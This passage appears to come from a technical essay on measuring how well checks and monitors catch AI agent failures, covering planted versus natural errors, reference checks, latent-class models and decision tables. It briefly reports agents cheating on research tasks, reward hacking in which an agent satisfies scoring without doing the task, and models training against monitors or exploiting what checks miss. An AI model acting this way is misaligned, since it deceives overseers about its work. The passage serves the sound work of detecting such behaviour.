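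Some evidence suggests that planted errors can be realistic. In *CORRECT* (2025), people looked at a mixture of planted and genuine errors in agent runs and could hardly tell them apart. They took 47.1% of the planted errors for genuine and recognised only 42.3% of the genuine ones. But a set of realistic errors can still give a misleading catch rate if its proportions differ from those of real failures. Suppose a check catches 95% of cases where the agent never issued a refund and 50% of cases where it sent the refund to the wrong account. If the test set has equal numbers of each, the check's catch rate is 72.5%. If nine in ten real failures are of the second kind, its catch rate on real failures is 54.5%.

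Evaluators therefore need natural failures too, which can be hard to find. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) looked for cases of agents cheating in research tasks, but the natural ones were rare and covered only a few types of cheating. Its benchmark combines 41 natural cases with 128 planted ones. An evaluator who uses both kinds should report a separate catch rate for each, because a much higher rate on the planted failures would suggest that they are too easy.

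### A better check on a random subset

The evaluator can also find natural failures by running a more laborious *reference check*, such as calling the customer's bank, on a random subset of claims. If the reference check is right, *s* is the share of the successes it finds that the ordinary check passes, and *t* is the share of the failures it finds that the ordinary check fails. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this procedure for model judges.

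The drawback is that failures may be rare. If 7% of claims are false, 100 reference checks find about seven failures, far too few to estimate *t* well. Finding 59 failures would take about 840 checks. On one dataset in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), only three labels were available for estimating the judge's specificity, and three of the four rates produced by the Rogan–Gladen correction were negative. The paper also notes that its labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, which pulls their labels towards it. Whoever runs the reference check shouldn't see the ordinary check's result.

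The correction is also less reliable when the check is weak, because it divides by *s* + *t* − 1. If this divisor is 0.7, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate becomes 1.4 points in the estimated success rate. If it is 0.18, the same error becomes about 5.5 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that PPI++ was steadier with weak judges. PPI++ uses reference checks of the agent in question instead of *s* and *t*, but the evaluator still needs both rates to decide whether to check an individual claim.

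### Comparing imperfect checks with each other

When no check is good enough to serve as a reference, an evaluator can use a *latent-class model*, which treats the truth as a hidden variable and estimates the accuracy of several checks from how often they agree. If three checks examine every claim, there are eight possible combinations of passes and fails. Their shares give seven independent numbers, which matches the seven unknowns, θ and the values of *s* and *t* for each check. Two checks aren't enough because they give only three numbers for five unknowns.

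This works only if the checks make their errors independently once we know whether the agent succeeded. Under that assumption, the covariance between the results of checks 1 and 2, with a pass counting as 1 and a fail as 0, is

θ(1 − θ)(*s*₁ + *t*₁ − 1)(*s*₂ + *t*₂ − 1)

so any agreement beyond chance must come from the truth. The three pairs of checks show how the checks compare, and the frequency with which all three pass settles the rest, provided that each check is better than chance.

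If the checks share errors, the method overestimates their accuracy. Three copies of the same check always agree, so the method would rate all three as perfect and estimate the success rate at 74% instead of 77%. Language models that read the same log are closer to identical copies than to independent checks, as Kohli found with correlated judges.

The US tax authority, the IRS, uses a related method to estimate how much its random audits miss. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report from the US Government Accountability Office, explains that even these audits miss unreported income because examiners differ in skill. The IRS compares examiners who audited similar returns and estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found. This raises estimated underreporting of individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, so nearly half of the total is tax that no audit detected.

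IRS officials don't know whether the adjustment is too large or too small. If all examiners miss something, comparing their results won't reveal it, and if some report errors that aren't there, the method may adjust the others' results to match. In a pilot, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different problems than the usual examiners did. The IRS also can't validate the method by auditing the same taxpayer twice, but an evaluator can check the same run several times, as long as the checks don't change its state.

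### Deciding with a range for *s* and *t*

The evaluator may still know only a range for the accuracy of its checks. Suppose 74% of a random sample passed, *s* is 0.9, and *t* is between 0.6 and 0.9. Each value of *t* implies a different success rate, and the table shows the resulting loss per claim in the running case.

| *t* | True success rate | Loss from accepting | Loss from rejecting | Loss from checking |
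|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 68% | 32.0 | 13.6 | 19.2 |
| 0.7 | 73% | 26.7 | 14.7 | 14.5 |
| 0.8 | 77% | 22.9 | 15.4 | 11.1 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 20.0 | 16.0 | 8.6 |

An evaluator that wants to minimize its worst-case loss should reject these claims, because rejecting never loses more than 16 while checking can lose 19.2. A Bayesian evaluator weights the rows by how likely it thinks they are. If it thinks all four are equally likely, it should check, because checking loses 13.3 on average and rejecting loses 14.9. If it gave the first row a higher probability and divided the rest equally among the other three, it would reject only when the first row's probability exceeded about 42%.

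Uncertainty about *s* widens the range further. If *s* might be 0.8 instead of 0.9, the success rate could be as high as 91%, and accepting without a check would be best for some combinations. The worst-case choice is still to reject, with a maximum loss of 18.3. If all eight combinations are equally likely, the Bayesian choice is still to check.

The worst-case choice makes sense when a single bad outcome would be ruinous, or when agents can find and exploit whatever the check misses. Otherwise it gives up a lot of ordinary performance to guard against one unlikely situation. Bayrak and colleagues also found that many rules can tie for the same worst-case result, while most of them do poorly under ordinary conditions. They therefore look for a rule that no other rule can improve on in one situation without doing worse in another. The Bayesian choice depends on weights that someone has to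 set, but planted failures provide evidence for setting them.

The table also shows how much that evidence is worth. An evaluator that knew *t* would reject in the first row and check in the others, saving an average of 1.4 per claim compared with always checking. Over 1,000 claims, that saving is equivalent to 278 checks, so planting a few dozen failures is probably worthwhile.

### When accuracy changes

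A catch rate measured on one agent may not hold for another. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. When stronger models wrote the answers, verifiers caught a substantially smaller share of the wrong ones and passed a slightly larger share of the right ones. The explanation, that a better agent makes fewer obvious mistakes, probably still applies even though these models are now old. On harder problems, the main change was that verifiers passed a smaller share of the correct answers.

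Fiedler measured the index *s* + *t* − 1 for one judge on biology questions and found 0.53 for one model's answers but only 0.18 for another's. With the running losses, that judge would be worth using on some claims from the first model but none from the second. In one comparison of two models, a correction that used the same *s* and *t* for both ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. An evaluator comparing agents should therefore measure its check's accuracy on each of them.

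Different tasks can have a similar effect. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could recognise *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies the scoring without doing the task. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.96 overall. But for the four strongest detectors with complete results, the catch rate was 25–28 points lower on two datasets of long tool-use runs than on the other data. The datasets also differ in length and type of cheating, so the cause isn't clear. If *t* fell from 0.8 to 0.55 in the running case, the interval for checking would shrink from 0.66–0.91 to 0.79–0.88, and the refund claims at *p* = 0.89 would no longer be worth checking.

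*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) finds that monitors with similar accuracy before training can perform very differently once a model trains against them.

An evaluator can't detect such changes from the pass rate alone. If the pass rate rises from 74% to 78%, the agent's success rate may have improved from 77% to 83%, or the check's catch rate may have fallen from 80% to about 63%. The evaluator can tell these apart by regularly mixing new planted failures into the claims it checks, without telling whoever runs the checks which ones are planted. It should also model new planted failures on every natural failure that a reference check or customer complaint reveals, because the old ones didn't represent those failures.
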